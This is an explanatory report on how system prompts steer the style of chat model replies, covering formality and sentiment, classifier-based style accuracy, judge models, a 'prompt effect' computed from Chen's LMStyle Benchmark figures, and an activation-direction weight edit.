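# Controlling the style of chat model replies with prompts, and measuring whether it worked

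## What it means to control the style of a reply

A chat model is a language model that answers messages in conversation. The style of a reply is the way it expresses its content. The model's developer can change this style by adding a request, such as "reply formally", to the model's instructions. A bank may want an assistant that sounds official, and a tutoring company may want one that sounds encouraging. Both need to check whether the request worked, which is harder than writing it.

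Suppose a user writes, "The taxi drivers are on strike again." Four replies are possible, among many others:

| Requested style | Reply |
|---|---|
| Formal | "That is regrettable. May I ask why they are striking?" |
| Informal | "Ugh, that sucks. What are they striking about?" |
| Positive | "That's great news! It gives us more reasons to take the bus." |
| Negative | "That's terrible news. What are we going to do now?" |

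*LMStyle Benchmark* (Chen, 2024), a test of styled replies, used this message and the last two replies to teach human raters how to score positivity. The reply about the bus gets 100 out of 100, and the one about terrible news gets 0.

The formal and informal replies express the same regret about the strike and the same request for the reason, in different words. Linguists call this variation register, the level of formality suited to a situation, from casual to official. *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text* (Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger, 2021), a survey of the field, illustrates it with "His work was impressive and worthy of appreciation" and "His work was damn good". Slang, contractions and dropped words are signs of informal language, and people use more formal language when they think the other person is their social superior. Most experiments use only two labels,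 formal and informal, though researchers often regard them as the ends of a continuum.

The positive and negative replies, however, give opposite opinions of the strike: one welcomes it and the other deplores it. Sentiment is the expression of a favourable or unfavourable opinion, and the research counts positive and negative sentiment as styles alongside formality. Troiano and colleagues compare "this restaurant has awesome pizza" with "this restaurant has awful pizza", which are stylistically about the same but give opposite verdicts on the food. They agree with Tikhonov and Yamshchikov, who argued in 2018 that sentiment is part of a text's content, so an instruction to change the sentiment and keep the content contradicts itself. Prabhumoye and colleagues, also in 2018, relaxed the instruction so that the new text need only keep the purpose of the old one, such as offering a critique.

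Some of the examples that researchers show to models change the facts as well as the style. A prompt in *Are Large Language Models Actually Good at Text Style Transfer?* (2024) defines the task as changing sentiment while leaving unrelated content alone. But its example of a correct answer describes a different event, because a man who "patiently waited on her" becomes a man who "hung up on her".

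Researchers still treated sentiment as a style, largely because many labelled reviews were available and it is easy to detect whether a text is positive or negative. This makes the scores harder to interpret. Making a reply more negative usually means changing the opinion it expresses, while making it more formal mainly changes the wording, so a high negativity score may show only that the model expressed a different opinion.

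### Chat models and system prompts

A language model first learns to predict what comes next in a very large body of text. At that stage it is as likely to continue a user's message as to answer it. Developers therefore train it further on requests paired with good answers, a step called instruction tuning. The resulting model also follows requests that were not in its training examples, including requests about tone.

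The developer's requests usually go into the system prompt, text placed before the conversation to set how the model should behave. Microsoft lists setting "tone and communication style" among the typical uses of a system prompt. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* says that giving the model a role there, even in one sentence, focuses its behaviour and tone. The guide's sample code passes the system text and the user's message in separate fields. The style prompt is the part of a prompt that asks for a style.

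A model has a default style even without a style prompt. In February 2025, OpenAI described its models' default conversational style as warm, empathetic and helpful. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, includes defaults that developers or users can override. A style prompt therefore either moves the model away from its default style or asks for something the default already supplies.

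### Rewrites and replies

Most of the tools for measuring style come from an older task, in which a system rewords an existing text in a desired style. In an example from Troiano and colleagues, "Please, let us know of your needs" becomes "What do you want?" They write the task as p(t′ | s, t), where t′ is the new text, s is the desired style, and t is the original text.

A styled reply is a new answer to a message. The model receives a message m and has to produce a reply r in style s, so the matching expression would be p(r | s, m). This expression has no original text t because nobody has written an unstyled version of the reply that the styled one ought to match.

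This matters because researchers judge rewrites on three counts, and one of them needs the original:

- Style accuracy is the share of outputs that have the requested style. A style classifier, meaning a model trained on labelled examples to assign a style to a text, usually does the counting.
- Content preservation is how far the rewrite keeps the meaning of its original. A common measure, BLEU, counts the word sequences that two texts share. Others convert both texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measure how close the lists are.
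- Fluency is whether the text reads naturally. The usual stand-in is perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the words, so that lower is better.

Style accuracy is the easiest measure to apply to replies, since a classifier can label a reply as easily as a rewrite. It is unclear how much of the conversation the classifier should see, because a remark may be sarcastic only in context. In *Controlling Style in Generated Dialogue*, Smith, Gonzalez-Rico and colleagues (2020) tested classification of 217 styles with and without the previous message. Their classifier matched the human-assigned style 13.0% of the time with that message and 12.6% without it.

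Content preservation does not carry over to replies. If the user's message took the place of the original, a model that repeated the message back in more formal English would score very well but be useless to talk to. Comparing the reply with one that a person wrote is a little better, but as Smith and colleagues observe, a message has more than one valid reply. On Chen's rating screen, four models asked for formal answers to an offer of weed all declined, but one replied "No, I don't smoke" and another "No thank you, I do not use illegal drugs". Only the second mentions the law, yet neither reply distorts the other.

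Fluency still matters in a reply, but it is a weaker test of quality than it is for a rewrite, because a fluent reply can be irrelevant. "Let's go shopping" is fluent English, but it doesn't respond to news of a taxi strike. In a rewriting task, measuring content preservation would catch this kind of failure. For replies, researchers have turned to measuring appropriateness, which is how well the reply suits the message it answers, including its coherence and fluency.

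A rewritten reply in a conversation can pass the three older tests of style, meaning and grammar and still be inappropriate. In *Conversation Style Transfer using Few-Shot Learning*, Roy, Shu and colleagues (2023) prompted models to reword the agent's side of customer-service conversations. In one example, a customer has had an accident and wants to file an insurance claim. The original agent asks, "What is your insurance number?" The restyled agent says, "I am happy to hear that", and then asks for the number. The new version sounds more like a human agent, makes the same request and has no grammatical mistakes. Roy and colleagues rate it high on style and correct on meaning but fail it on appropriateness, which they score separately to catch replies like this.

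### From trained systems to prompts

Early rewriting systems learned from paired texts, much as translation software does. In 2012 Xu and colleagues built one from Shakespeare's plays and their modern English equivalents. In 2018 Rao and Tetreault released a collection of about 110,000 informal and formal sentence pairs, and much of the later work on formality relied on it. Most styles have no such pairs, so other researchers used unpaired texts. Some found the words that carry a style and replaced them, while others tried to separate style from content inside the model.

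Around 2020, researchers began applying similar methods to conversation. Smith and colleagues compared three ways of making dialogue models with 2.7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) reply in a chosen style, such as "curious" or "casual". Further training on conversations with the name of the style attached worked best, but a new set of styles required finding labelled examples and training again.

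Prompting made it possible to change a text's style without training a model for the task. *Text Style Transfer* (Mukherjee and Dušek, 2024) credits Reif and colleagues (circulated in 2021, published at a conference in 2022) with treating style transfer as a request to rewrite a sentence. They gave a general-purpose language model the request along with a few worked examples. Suzgun and colleagues (2022) had the model write several candidates and then picked the best. *From Instruction to Output* (2026), a survey of prompting, attributes the appeal of this approach to its flexibility and low cost compared with methods that need paired data.

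Prompted replies came shortly afterwards. In 2022, Han and colleagues prompted models to answer questions in the manner of fictional characters. From 2023, the work expanded to general styles and ordinary chat models; ten of the eleven models in Chen's benchmark date from that year. Chen's prompt was a template of sample exchanges with the name of the style at the end, which is quite different from what a developer would write today. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* (2026) is closer to current practice because it puts the style request in a system prompt. It compares the resulting replies with neutral replies to the same messages.

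### From a high score to a claim of control

Classifiers now share the work of scoring with judges. A judge is a language model instructed to score or compare other models' replies. *Evaluating Text Style Transfer Evaluation* (2025) prints two such instructions for sentiment rewrites. The first asks for a 1 if the sentiment has changed as requested and a 0 if it has not. The second asks for a rating of content preservation from 1 to 5 that ignores any difference in sentiment. (What is left of "this restaurant has awful pizza" under that rule is, roughly, that the restaurant has pizza.)

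Neither instrument is much use unless its scores agree with people's, so researchers have people and the instrument score the same replies and compute the correlation between the two sets of scores. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no relation, and a negative value means that the instrument tends to give higher scores to replies that people rate lower. One version, Kendall's tau, uses only the order of the scores. Four replies to one message make six pairs, and if the instrument and the human rater order five of the pairs alike and one differently, tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Chen computes a similar correlation for each message, across the replies of four models, and averages over the messages. A high correlation shows that an instrument ranks replies much as people do, but not that its scores are at the right level, because adding twenty points to every score would leave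 the correlation unchanged.

With these tools, a researcher can report that a model's replies scored high for both the requested style and appropriateness. Concluding from those scores that the prompt controlled the style depends on five premises, any of which can be false even when the scores are high.

1. The score tracks the style that readers perceive. Small choices in the instrument can break this link. In *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing* (2026), the judge must answer yes or no, and the instructions reserve "no" for a reply that "clearly lacks the intended style". Under that rule a faintly formal reply counts the same as a very formal one.

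2. The reply would have differed without the prompt. *Evaluating Prompt Engineering Strategies for Sentiment Control in AI-Generated Texts* (2026) ran 80 queries, half factual and half subjective, with no emotion requested, and found the model's standard tone to be joyful to neutral, depending on the context. A prompt asking that model for joy would collect some credit for replies that were going to be joyful anyway.

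3. Appropriateness is judged fairly for every style. If a judge marks gloomy replies down for being gloomy, negative prompts will seem to damage the conversation and positive ones will seem harmless, whatever the replies are actually like.

4. Nothing else important changed. A prompt that asks for warmth may also lengthen the reply, and length can sway a judge's verdict on style. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* guards against this by generating five neutral replies to each message, averaging their word counts and then requesting that length in the neutral and the styled prompts alike. Length is easy to count, at least. A change in how confident or how accurate the reply is would be harder to spot.

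5. The style lasts. Chen's models each answered a single message, so their scores describe first replies. The user with the taxi strike will probably write back.

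## How a style prompt works and how well models follow it

A chat model writes its reply one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step the model gives a probability to every token that could come next, and the software picks one more or less at random, favouring the likelier ones. The model then works out fresh probabilities for the token after that. They depend on the system prompt, the user's message and whatever the reply already contains, so the probability of a whole styled reply is a product with one factor per token:

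p(r | s, m) = p(r₁ | s, m) × p(r₂ | s, m, r₁) × p(r₃ | s, m, r₁, r₂) × …

The style request s appears in every factor. In *Do Implicit Personalization and Explicit Styles Conflict?*, Song, Wu and colleagues (2026) set up the problem the same way, with the style instruction as part of the input.

Take the taxi strike again, with invented numbers. Suppose the reply can open only with "That is" or "Ugh, that is", and the next word can only be "regrettable" or "annoying".

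| | No style prompt | "Reply formally" |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of opening with "That is" | 60% | 95% |
| Chance of opening with "Ugh, that is" | 40% | 5% |
| Chance of "regrettable" after "That is" | 30% | 70% |
| Chance of "regrettable" after "Ugh, that is" | 2% | 10% |

Without the style prompt, "regrettable" appears in 0.60 × 0.30 + 0.40 × 0.02, or about 19% of replies. With it, the figure is 0.95 × 0.70 + 0.05 × 0.10, or 67%. Part of the rise comes from the opening, because a formal start makes a formal adjective more likely. If the prompt were removed after the opening was written, "regrettable" would appear in about 29% of replies. The rest of the rise comes from the prompt still influencing the model when it generates the adjective.

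The same arithmetic explains why a style prompt sometimes fails. One reply in twenty still opens with "Ugh", and nine in ten of those go on to use "annoying". A style prompt makes the requested style more likely but doesn't guarantee it, so a single reply is weak evidence about whether the prompt works. *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* therefore samples five styled replies to each message.

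Developers used to steer a reply by writing its first words themselves, which is called prefilling. Anthropic has stopped accepting prefilled replies for its models from Claude 4.6 onwards, saying that these models follow instructions well enough to make most prefilling unnecessary.

### From one word to a set of samples

The shortest style prompts change one word in a fixed template. The template in *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents* names the topic of the conversation and adds "Please be {style_feature} in your response". The slot takes one of thirteen adjectives, such as "friendly", "professional" or "curious", which the researchers collected from the prompts in 125 papers on conversational agents. This suits experiments because the prompts for two styles differ by a single word. However, the adjective can be ambiguous. "Professional" might mean no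 contractions, plenty of jargon, or no small talk.

A style prompt can be as short as "Please be friendly", but a longer sentence can spell out what the style consists of. In their "Critical" instruction, for example, Song and colleagues ask for "directly pointing out flaws or problems and avoiding overly balanced phrasing". Longer sentences also tend to combine styles. Song and colleagues include humour in their "Warm" instruction and formality in their "Concise" one, so a high warmth score might reflect humour rather than warmth.

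A template can also hold a whole style description instead of an adjective. *Interpreting Style Representations via Style-Eliciting Prompts* (2026) uses such a template and adds a rule that the answer should clearly show the style but never mention the style instruction. Without this rule, a model might begin "Here is a formal answer", and a judge could give the right label from that phrase alone.

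The paragraph-long prompts in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, by Xu and Sheng, list vocabulary, punctuation and attitudes. The optimistic prompt specifies energetic language, exclamation points and positive adjectives. The poetic one specifies Shakespearean English, with "thees" and "thous", and includes four lines of sample verse. These prompts replace a vague label with features that anyone could check. They can also dictate opinions, as the pessimistic prompt does with its claims that human existence is meaningless and that technology only speeds up destruction.

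Sample replies can set a style without naming it. Roy and colleagues chose this approach because labels describe conversations badly. They ran a politeness classifier on customer-service replies from Chipotle, a restaurant chain, and Virgin Trains, a railway company. The scores were almost the same (0.51 and 0.50), though the Chipotle agent wrote "Bummer. I'm so sorry" and the Virgin Trains agent only asked whether the customer had tried another device.

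Roy and colleagues have the model first strip the style from a conversation and then add the target style. The model learns both steps from a few sample conversations in the prompt, each paired with a style-free version written by people. Since a reply to an angry customer is a poor example for a reply to a cheerful one, they select the samples most similar in meaning to the new conversation and put the closest match last, next to the text that the model has to restyle.

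### Which kind works better

There is little evidence on whether to prompt for a style with a word, a sentence, a paragraph or a set of samples. None of the works above tests all four on the same model with the same messages and scores the replies the same way. Only a few partial comparisons exist.

A one-word prompt is often enough to change the style of a reply. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, a judge compared a styled reply with a neutral reply to the same message, shown in random order, and picked the one that showed more of the requested quality. The win rate is the share of comparisons the styled reply won, and 50% means the prompt made no difference. Across eight models, one-word prompts generally shifted replies towards the requested style, but by varying amounts. Replies prompted with "curious" won 87% of comparisons with Llama-3.1-8B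 in everyday conversation, while replies prompted with "expert" won only 60% with Gemma-4-E4B in task-oriented requests. The 60% figure is hard to interpret, because the word may have been too weak or the neutral replies may already have sounded expert.

An explicit style instruction can outweigh samples of a user's writing. Song and colleagues tested systems that imitate a particular user, including one that puts the user's earlier writing in the prompt. When they added a style instruction, the output tended to lose much of its resemblance to the user's writing. The warm and critical instructions reduced the resemblance most, while the concise one sometimes helped. On titles for scholarly papers, it raised an unpersonalised model's word overlap with the papers' actual titles from 0.426 to 0.441. The tests covered headlines, titles and reworded tweets rather than conversation, but a developer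 who pastes in samples of a brand's voice and adds "be warm" may also find that the instruction weakens the effect of the samples.

Samples alone have limits too. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) gave models five pieces by an everyday author in its standard prompt, and they still struggled to imitate the author's style. Having the model describe the samples first may help. *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* (2025) had models analyse the register of the samples, using a framework from the linguist Douglas Biber, before rewriting a text. This matched or improved on other prompts in strength of style and preserved much more of the text's meaning, though the second gain applies only to rewrites.

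Anthropic calls examples one of the most reliable ways to steer tone, and advises developers to vary them so that the model does not copy an accidental pattern. It also recommends asking for what is wanted instead of forbidding what is not, and writing the prompt in a format similar to the one desired. These recommendations are plausible, and the last fits the way earlier text changes the probability of later text, but Anthropic gives no measurements to support them. A longer prompt is not necessarily better. Anthropic reports in *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* that it cut more than 80% of the system prompt of Claude Code, its programming assistant, with no measurable loss for its newer models. The tests measured coding, so they do not show how much detail a style prompt needs.

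### Prompts against training and editing

Xu and Sheng compared prompting with two methods that change the model itself. The first was preference fine-tuning, further training on pairs of replies where one is better than the other, and they used 10,000 samples per style. The second was their own method, which edits the model's weights to produce a style without a prompt. They tested Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model from 2024, on messages from a set of 320 harmless requests. The eight styles were happy, sad, concise, verbose, Chinese, French, poetic and rap.

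GPT-4o judged both style accuracy, which Xu and Sheng call adherence, and quality, which it scored out of 10. These are the averages over the eight styles:

| Method | Style accuracy | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, no style prompt | 0 | 7.89 |
| System prompt | 0.99 | 7.62 |
| Preference fine-tuning | 0.82 | 7.71 |
| Weight edit, strength 1.0 | 0.45 | 5.23 |
| Weight edit, tuned strength | 0.95 | 7.13 |
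| Weight edit, then preference fine-tuning | 0.96 | 7.95 |

The system prompt has the highest style accuracy of all, but loses about a quarter of a point in quality. In Xu and Sheng's averages, it scores higher than their edit on both measures, although they write that the edit matches system prompts on quality and gives "substantially higher style adherence". The system prompt also scores higher on both for the poetic style, with 0.97 for accuracy and 7.58 for quality, compared with 0.92 and 7.17 for the tuned edit.

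The results support the claim only for blended styles. The system prompt drops to 0.75 on these, while the edit scores 0.95 for pessimistic and poetic together and 0.92 for emoji and poetic together. Prompts may well be worse at combining styles, but this comparison is weak evidence for it. The system prompt has only one row, the table doesn't identify which blend that row is for, and Xu and Sheng write elsewhere in the paper that system prompts offer no ready baseline for blending.

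The average of 0.99 across eight styles means that no single style scored below about 0.88, even allowing for rounding, so this small model followed all eight prompts nearly every time. But most of these styles, such as Chinese or rap couplets, are easy for a judge to recognize, and the prompts described the styles at length. The result is much weaker evidence of how well the model would follow a request for slightly more formal English.

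The original model's score of zero is also odd. The judge's instructions were so lenient that some of a chat model's replies should have passed as happy or verbose even without a style prompt. If the true score is well above zero, part of the 0.99 is due to the model's default style rather than the prompt.

### What the prompt changes inside the model

The weight edit is more interesting for what it suggests about prompts than as a rival to them. As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token. These numbers are called activations, and the model computes the probabilities of the next token from them. Xu and Sheng ran 10,000 instructions through the model twice, once with a style prompt and once without, and recorded the activations at the last token, just before the reply begins. For each layer they subtracted one list from the other and averaged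 the differences:

r = average over all instructions x of [h_style(x) − h_neutral(x)]

Here h_style(x) and h_neutral(x) are the activations with and without the style prompt. Averaging their differences over many instructions removes what is specific to any one instruction. For example, if each activation were a list of only two numbers, and three instructions gave differences of (2, 1), (2, −1) and (2, 0), the average would be (2, 0). This average keeps the 2 that the style prompt adds every time, because the second number varies with the topic and cancels out.

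Xu and Sheng scaled the result to a length of 1, which leaves a pure direction, r̂. They tried the direction from each layer in turn and had a GPT-4-based evaluator pick the one that gave the best styled replies. Then they changed the matrices W through which the layers write their output:

W′ = W + α r̂ r̂ᵀ W

This multiplies the output's component along r̂ by 1 + α and leaves the rest unchanged. The best values of α were between 1.1 and 1.4, so the edit more than doubles that component.

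After the edit, the model wrote in the requested style 95% of the time with no style prompt. Much of a style prompt's effect therefore seems to be general, roughly the same whatever the question is about. This fits the account in terms of tokens, since an effect that persists from step to step would shift the probabilities at every word.

There are two reasons to be careful with this. First, one row of the results makes little sense. At strength 1.0, the edit should change the model less than the stronger, tuned edit does, yet quality falls to 5.23, far below both the original model and the tuned edit. Xu and Sheng put this down to poor scaling, which does not explain why a weaker edit would do more harm. Second, a prompt can evidently carry details that a single averaged direction loses, even when that direction is enough to produce a style. When they tried to build in a very specific character,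 a botanist specialising in subtropical orchids, the edited model gave inconsistent replies and lacked the expertise that a prompt brought out.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) computes similar directions for 53 personality traits. For each trait, the researchers prompted a model with opposite instructions, then subtracted the average activations of replies without the trait from those of replies with it. They averaged over all the tokens of the reply instead of measuring only at the last token before it, so their directions combine the effect of the prompt with the effect of the styled words already written. The taxi example separates these two effects.

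### Style settings in ChatGPT and Claude

People can choose a style from a menu without writing a system prompt. OpenAI offers a default for ChatGPT and six other "personalities": Professional, Friendly, Candid, Quirky, Efficient and Cynical. According to OpenAI, the choice affects how ChatGPT communicates but not its abilities or safety rules. The chosen style may not carry over into an email or code that the user asks for, and a saved preference or an instruction in the conversation can override it.

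OpenAI describes its Professional style as formal, polished and precise, but few readers would call two of its own sample replies formal. The reply to a question about how to spend a rainy day begins, "Curl up mode is absolutely allowed here". The reply about teaching a raccoon to use a tennis racket includes a warning not to expect "a furry little Serena Williams".

ChatGPT has separate settings for turning warmth, enthusiasm, formatting and emojis up or down. OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* describes the lower warmth setting as a more neutral tone with "the same response length and completeness", presumably because the model might otherwise shorten its replies too.

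A preset's style can come from training as well as from its prompt. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) includes part of the system prompt for Nerdy, a ChatGPT personality that the company retired in March 2026. The excerpt instructs the model to be a playful, enthusiastic mentor and doesn't mention goblins. Yet Nerdy produced 66.7% of the mentions of goblins in ChatGPT's replies, though it produced only 2.5% of the replies. OpenAI traced the habit to a training reward that was meant to encourage the Nerdy style but had favoured metaphors with creatures. During training, the mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in replies without the Nerdy prompt as in replies with it. So the same prompt might produce quite a different character in another company's model, and training for one preset can alter a model's default style.

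Defaults also change between versions. OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6.2* describes GPT-6.2 Astra as more concise and direct than earlier models, and advises developers who switch to it to reconsider instructions such as "be concise". A prompt that corrected the old model may overcorrect the new one. One of OpenAI's programming interfaces also now places text from its "instructions" field after the conversation instead of before it, so OpenAI tells developers to put reusable instructions in a separate message at the start. It gives processing cost, not style, as the reason.

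Anthropic's *Tailor Claude's responses to your personal style* introduced Formal, Concise and Explanatory presets, along with custom styles that Claude generated from a user's uploaded writing. *Styles are moving to skills* announces that the company is removing all three presets and converting custom styles into "skills", which users switch on with a typed command. Users can also describe the tone they want in their general instructions, which apply to every conversation.

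Claude Code offers a menu of styles, including a Concise one. Anthropic's *Output styles* describes a style as a set of instructions that the software sends with every request. Anthropic adds that nothing enforces these instructions, and directs developers to other features for anything that has to happen every time.

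## Style accuracy: counting replies with a classifier

Since nothing forces a model to follow a style prompt, a developer has to check the replies, usually by having a classifier label them and calculating style accuracy. For n replies to a request for style s, the formula is

style accuracy = (1/n) × Σ 1[c(rᵢ) = s]

where c(rᵢ) is the classifier's label for reply number i, and 1[…] equals 1 when the statement in the brackets is true and 0 when it is false. If the classifier labels 670 of 1,000 replies formal after a request for formality, style accuracy is 67%.

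Most classifiers produce a probability, which the researcher turns into a label by choosing a cut-off. *Steering Large Language Models with Register Analysis for Arbitrary Style Transfer* sets the cut-off for formality at 0.5, so replies with probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 count equally, while a reply with 0.49 adds nothing to the count.

*Human Judgement as a Compass to Navigate Automatic Metrics for Formality Transfer* (Lai, Mao and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 45 papers on rewriting and found that more than 80% used a style classifier. They did not all use the same one, and *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* (Mir, Felbo and colleagues, 2019) had already warned that this can make scores from different papers impossible to compare. For example, the same replies might score 80% with one classifier and 60% with another.

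### How a classifier learns a style

To make a classifier, researchers usually start with a language model such as BERT or RoBERTa, which is built to analyse text rather than hold a conversation. They train it on examples labelled by people, adjusting its parameters until its labels mostly match theirs. Which replies the classifier labels "formal" therefore depends on what the examples labelled "formal" have in common.

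For formality, many of those examples come from Yahoo Answers, a website where people answered each other's questions. For *Dear Sir or Madam, May I Introduce the GYAFC Dataset*, Rao and Tetreault (2018) took informal sentences about entertainment and relationships from the site and paid online workers to rewrite them formally. "Gotta see both sides of the story" became "You have to consider both sides of the story". In a sample of the rewrites, 47% rephrased something, 46% changed capital letters, 40% changed punctuation and 12% expanded contractions.

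Much of the workers' rewriting was tidying up, and the results are not very formal. *Casual as an Anchor* (Yu, Koh and colleagues, 2026) points out that people rated the formal versions only 0.38 on average, on a scale from −3 (very informal) to 3 (very formal). Yu and colleagues ran a conventional classifier on about 100,000 of these sentences, and it labelled 91.1% of them formal. They then had GPT-4o check a sample of 1,000 against a stricter definition based on hedging, passive constructions and nouns in place of verbs, and only 9.8% passed.

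This gap is mostly a disagreement about what "formal" means. Under the strict definition, a formal writer says "It appears that an unexpected event occurred, the nature of which remains unclear", and few companies want an assistant that talks like that. But the looser definition causes trouble for chat models, because many of them write complete sentences with correct capitals and punctuation whatever the developer asks for. A classifier trained on tidied-up sentences may label those replies formal even when they are quite chatty.

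The choice of examples also affects a classifier's test accuracy. Lai and colleagues trained one BERT classifier on the Yahoo pairs, and it reached 94.4% accuracy. They trained another on an older collection of sentences with human ratings, counting any sentence rated 1 or lower as informal, and it reached 58.6%. With that cut-off, the average formal sentence in the Yahoo collection would count as informal, which may explain much of the difference.

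Sentiment classifiers have more varied training material. SiEBERT, the one Chen used, is a large version of RoBERTa trained on 15 collections of reviews, tweets and similar texts. According to its Hugging Face page, *SiEBERT*, the model correctly labels 93.2% of new texts from those collections on average. Accuracy drops by only about three percentage points when the texts come from a collection left out of its training.

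SiEBERT has only two labels, positive and negative. This is reasonable for product reviews, since most reviewers have an opinion. But an agent who asks "What is your insurance number?" hasn't expressed one, and the classifier still labels the question positive or negative.

### One prompt, eleven models

In *LMStyle Benchmark*, Chen used these classifiers to count styled replies from eleven models. Those models are far behind today's, so the percentages are now mainly of historical interest, but the problems they reveal are not specific to old models.

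Chen took the first 1,000 turns from each of two collections of conversations, DailyDialog and Blended Skill Talk, and had every model reply to each turn in four styles: formal, informal, positive and negative. The prompt began with five sample exchanges in no particular style, such as a person answering a question about hobbies with "Yes, I like collecting things". It then gave the new message and a label for the model to continue, such as "Formal Response:", with only the style word changing between styles.

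This design makes it easy to add a style, because nobody has to write sample replies for it. But it is also a weak way to request a style, because the word "Formal" appears once, after five casual exchanges that a model might imitate instead.

To label the replies for formality, Chen used a version of RoBERTa trained on Rao and Tetreault's pairs and on the older collection of rated sentences. These are some of the results for DailyDialog, with two columns added:

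| Model | Style accuracy, formal | Style accuracy, informal | Average | Prompt effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 12.1% | 94.2% | 53% | 6 points |
| Alpaca-7B | 44.6% | 94.4% | 70% | 39 points |
| Vicuna-7B | 67.1% | 94.1% | 81% | 61 points |
| Falcon-7B | 88.7% | 17.5% | 53% | 6 points |
| Falcon-7B-Instruct | 92.2% | 13.6% | 53% | 6 points |

The requested style had little effect on either model. Whichever style Chen asked for, the classifier labelled most of LLaMA-7B's replies informal and most of Falcon-7B's formal. Falcon-7B therefore scores high in the first column, for formal requests, while LLaMA-7B scores low there and high in the second, for informal requests. A high score in one column alone doesn't show that a model followed the request.

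### Separating the prompt from the default style

The prompt effect measures how much the request changed. It is the share of replies labelled formal when the prompt asks for formality, minus the share labelled formal when the prompt asks for informality. Because there are only two labels, the second share is 100% minus the style accuracy for informal replies. So the calculation comes down to adding the two accuracies and subtracting 100:

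prompt effect = formal accuracy + informal accuracy − 100

For LLaMA-7B, the classifier labelled 12.1% of replies formal after a formal request and 5.8% after an informal one, a difference of 6.3 points. For Falcon-7B, the shares were 88.7% and 82.5%, a difference of 6.2 points. For Vicuna-7B, they were 67.1% and 5.9%, a difference of 61.2 points. Chen does not report these differences, which were calculated for this report from Chen's published percentages.

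Chen's summary table instead averages the formal and informal accuracies over both collections of conversations. This average is misleading because it always equals 50 plus half the prompt effect. A model that ignores the prompt completely gets 50%, which looks like partial success. Chen's figures of 53.0% for LLaMA-7B and 52.1% for Falcon-7B are barely above 50%.

The prompt effect also depends less on the choice of messages than formal or informal accuracy does, at least for Vicuna-7B. The model's formal accuracy was 67.1% on DailyDialog and 95.0% on Blended Skill Talk, while its informal accuracy was 94.1% on DailyDialog and 66.9% on Blended Skill Talk. Its replies were more formal overall on Blended Skill Talk, but the prompt effect was 62 points, almost the same as on DailyDialog. Someone who looked only at formal accuracy would wrongly conclude that the model followed the prompt much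 better on Blended Skill Talk.

Further training seems to have made some models more responsive to prompts. Alpaca and Vicuna are LLaMA models with additional training, and their prompt effects are far larger than LLaMA's. But Falcon-7B-Instruct did no better than Falcon-7B on DailyDialog and reached only 13 points on Blended Skill Talk.

LLaMA-7B and Falcon-7B have surprisingly different defaults, given that both received the same casual examples. Chen does not explain the difference, but formatting might be partly responsible. The sample exchanges have a space before each comma and full stop, and a classifier trained on corrected punctuation could label a reply differently depending on whether the model copied those spaces.

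Both models could use a style word. On DailyDialog, LLaMA-7B's style accuracy was 76.1% for positive replies and 85.7% for negative ones, a prompt effect of 62 points. Falcon-7B's effect was 59 points. Changing a reply's opinion was perhaps easier for these models than changing its register, but the two effects come from different classifiers, so their sizes are not strictly comparable.

The prompt effect doesn't show how much each of the two prompts changed the replies. Vicuna-7B's replies were 5.9% formal with the informal prompt and 67.1% formal with the formal prompt. The formal prompt caused the whole difference if about 6% of replies would have been formal without a style prompt, but the informal prompt caused it if that figure would have been about 67%. A developer who needs only one of the two styles should therefore also collect replies without a style prompt, which Chen did not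 do.

Mir and colleagues dealt with a similar problem in rewrites. They measured how far the classifier's probabilities moved between the original and the rewrite, and penalized movement in the wrong direction. This agreed with human ratings slightly better than counting labels did, with an average correlation of 0.56 instead of 0.54 for the better of their two classifiers. In a conversation, a reply can be compared with another reply to the same message, written under a different style prompt.

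### What classifier errors do to the count

Classifiers make mistakes, and the mistakes do not necessarily cancel out. Yu and colleagues compared three ways of labelling formality, using texts that human raters had scored above 2.5 or below −2.5 on the seven-point scale:

| Labelling method | Formal texts labelled correctly | Informal texts labelled correctly | All texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English-only classifier | 95.2% | 90.3% | 91.2% |
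| Multilingual classifier | 100% | 0% | 17.5% |
| GPT-4o with written definitions | 100% | 97.6% | 98.0% |

The multilingual classifier labelled every text formal, so it would give any model asked for formal replies a style accuracy of 100%. Its overall accuracy was low only because just 17.5% of the test texts were formal. If 80% had been formal, its accuracy would have been 80%, and it might have seemed adequate.

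GPT-4o did best, but Yu and colleagues tested only very formal and very informal texts, which are the easiest to tell apart. Most chat replies fall in between. The English-only classifier was also tested only on very formal and very informal texts, so its error rates are probably higher on ordinary replies.

If the error rates are known, it is possible to correct the count. Let t be the true share of formal replies. Let the true-positive rate, q, be the share of formal replies that the classifier labels formal, and let the false-positive rate, f, be the share of informal replies that it also labels formal. The observed share p then has two parts, the formal replies it recognises and the informal ones it gets wrong:

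p = t × q + (1 − t) × f

Rearranging this gives p − f = t × (q − f), and so

t = (p − f) / (q − f)

In words, the true share is the observed share minus the false-positive rate, all divided by the difference between the true-positive and false-positive rates. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the same formula and calls it the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the two researchers who published it in 1978 for medical screening tests.

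For the English-only classifier, q is 0.952 and f is 1 − 0.903, or 0.097. Suppose it labels 60% of a model's replies formal. The corrected share is (0.60 − 0.097) / (0.952 − 0.097), or about 59%, so the correction changes little. If it labels only 15% formal, the corrected share is (0.15 − 0.097) / 0.855, or about 6%, which means that more than half of the replies labeled formal are mislabeled.

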